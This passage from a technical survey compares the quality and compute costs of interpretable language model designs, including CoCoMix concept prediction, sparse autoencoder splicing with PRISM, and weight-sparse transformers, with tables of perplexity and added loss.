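The survey does not report how any of the three compares in loss with a matched black box, so they are better evidence of the range of possible designs than of how much quality each gives up.

### When predicted concepts improve training

Adding readable concepts to a language model can improve its quality. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) reports one case, using a method called CoCoMix. The concepts are features from a sparse autoencoder for a pretrained model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. For each token of training text, CoCoMix selects the features that most affect GPT-2's prediction of the next token. A new model learns to predict those features from its own hidden state. It compresses its predictions into one vector and inserts that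 vector after the token, where the later layers can use it.

The researchers compared three sizes with ordinary models that had the same number of active parameters, training each on 20 billion tokens.

| Model size | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, CoCoMix | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, CoCoMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 25.3 | 24.7 | 42.7% | 42.9% |
| 386 million | 16.3 | 15.9 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
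| 1.38 billion | 14.3 | 13.9 | 48.7% | 49.7% |

Loss improves by 0.024 to 0.028 nats at every size. In a longer run with 200 billion tokens, the largest CoCoMix model matched the ordinary one using 21.5% fewer tokens.

Training on fewer tokens doesn't necessarily take less compute, because the vectors that CoCoMix inserts double the number of positions that the later layers process. If it inserts them halfway through the network, computation per token rises by about half, and a model that needs 21.5% fewer tokens still uses about 18% more compute in total. Tack and colleagues acknowledge that CoCoMix uses more compute per token than ordinary training.

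The CoCoMix paper also tested two other explanations for the gain. One is that any guidance from an earlier model would help, but models trained to imitate the small GPT-2's predictions improved less on average. The other is that the extra positions help by themselves, but CoCoMix did better than models with blank "pause" positions, which used even more compute.

The concepts therefore seem to help the model without restricting it. The later layers receive the ordinary hidden states as well as the concept vectors, so the model gains information and loses none. The concepts are also autoencoder features, which aren't guaranteed to have names. CoCoMix is good evidence that learning to predict concepts can help a language model, but it doesn't show that a model can rely on concepts alone without performing worse.

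### Splicing a dictionary into a finished model

Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder to roughly estimate how much a stricter constraint would worsen a model's predictions. They pass a finished model's hidden state through the autoencoder, give the rest of the model only the reconstruction, and measure how much the loss rises. This forces the prediction through a dictionary of features, with no residual to correct reconstruction errors.

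Ley and colleagues did this at the last hidden state of three models trained on children's stories.

| Model | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT | 0.470 |
| Prototypes without the objectives tying them to real text | 0.332 |
| PRISM | 0.262 |

The ordinary GPT's added loss of 0.470 nats reduces the geometric mean of the probability it assigns to the true token by 37%. Training a model with readable structure reduced the added loss, probably because its hidden states already resembled combinations of a few vectors.

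These figures may overstate how much quality is lost with a readable dictionary, because the models weren't trained to use the reconstruction. A larger dictionary or more active features would probably also lower the figures. The loss with a *named* dictionary may be higher, though, since the autoencoder could use whatever features best reconstructed the hidden state. PRISM's own prototypes, which must also resemble real text, added 0.636 nats on their own, compared with 0.262 for the autoencoder. The two dictionaries may differ in size, so the gap may not be due only to that extra requirement.

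### Comparing the costs

The table compares the designs at the largest size for which the sources give a comparison.

| Design | What a person can read | Size tested | Cost | Change with scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Circuits throughout the model | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute at equal capability | Wider models do better, but larger ones are hard to keep readable |
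| Few active neurons | Feed-forward neurons | Five layers | Eight times as many neurons at equal loss | Untested |
| PRISM | Prototypes before the final layer | 1.6 billion parameters | 0.05 to 0.14 nats | No clear trend |
| CB-LLM text generator | Named concepts beside an unnamed channel | Pretrained language model | None, according to its developers | Untested |
| CoCoMix | Predicted features inside the model | 1.38 billion parameters | Gain of 0.03 nats, but more compute per token | Gain roughly constant |
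| Spliced autoencoder | Features before the final layer | 124 million parameters | 0.47 nats | Untested in these experiments |
| Backpack, codebook and B-cos models | Word senses, codes or input words | Small models for codebooks | No matched loss in the survey | Unknown for codebooks |

Interpretable models can lose quality even without preassigned names. The design that gives up the most in the table has none, and neither does PRISM, which is measurably worse than its controls. The loss seems to depend more on how much of the computation the constraint affects and whether information can bypass it. Weight sparsity restricts every layer and gives up a great deal. PRISM adds structure only at the end and keeps a residual, and it loses about a tenth of a nat. CoCoMix removes nothing from the model and performs slightly better.

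That pattern comes from models with different sizes, data and measures of readability, so it is suggestive at best. None of these experiments compares named and unnamed units in otherwise identical language models, which would directly measure how much more quality a model loses when its units are named. None of them shows a gap that reliably closes with scale, either. Widening a weight-sparse model improves the trade-off between capability and circuit size, but only within the range where researchers can still find readable circuits. A fair test for PRISM would repeat the comparison at several model sizes, with the same number of prototypes and the same number active.
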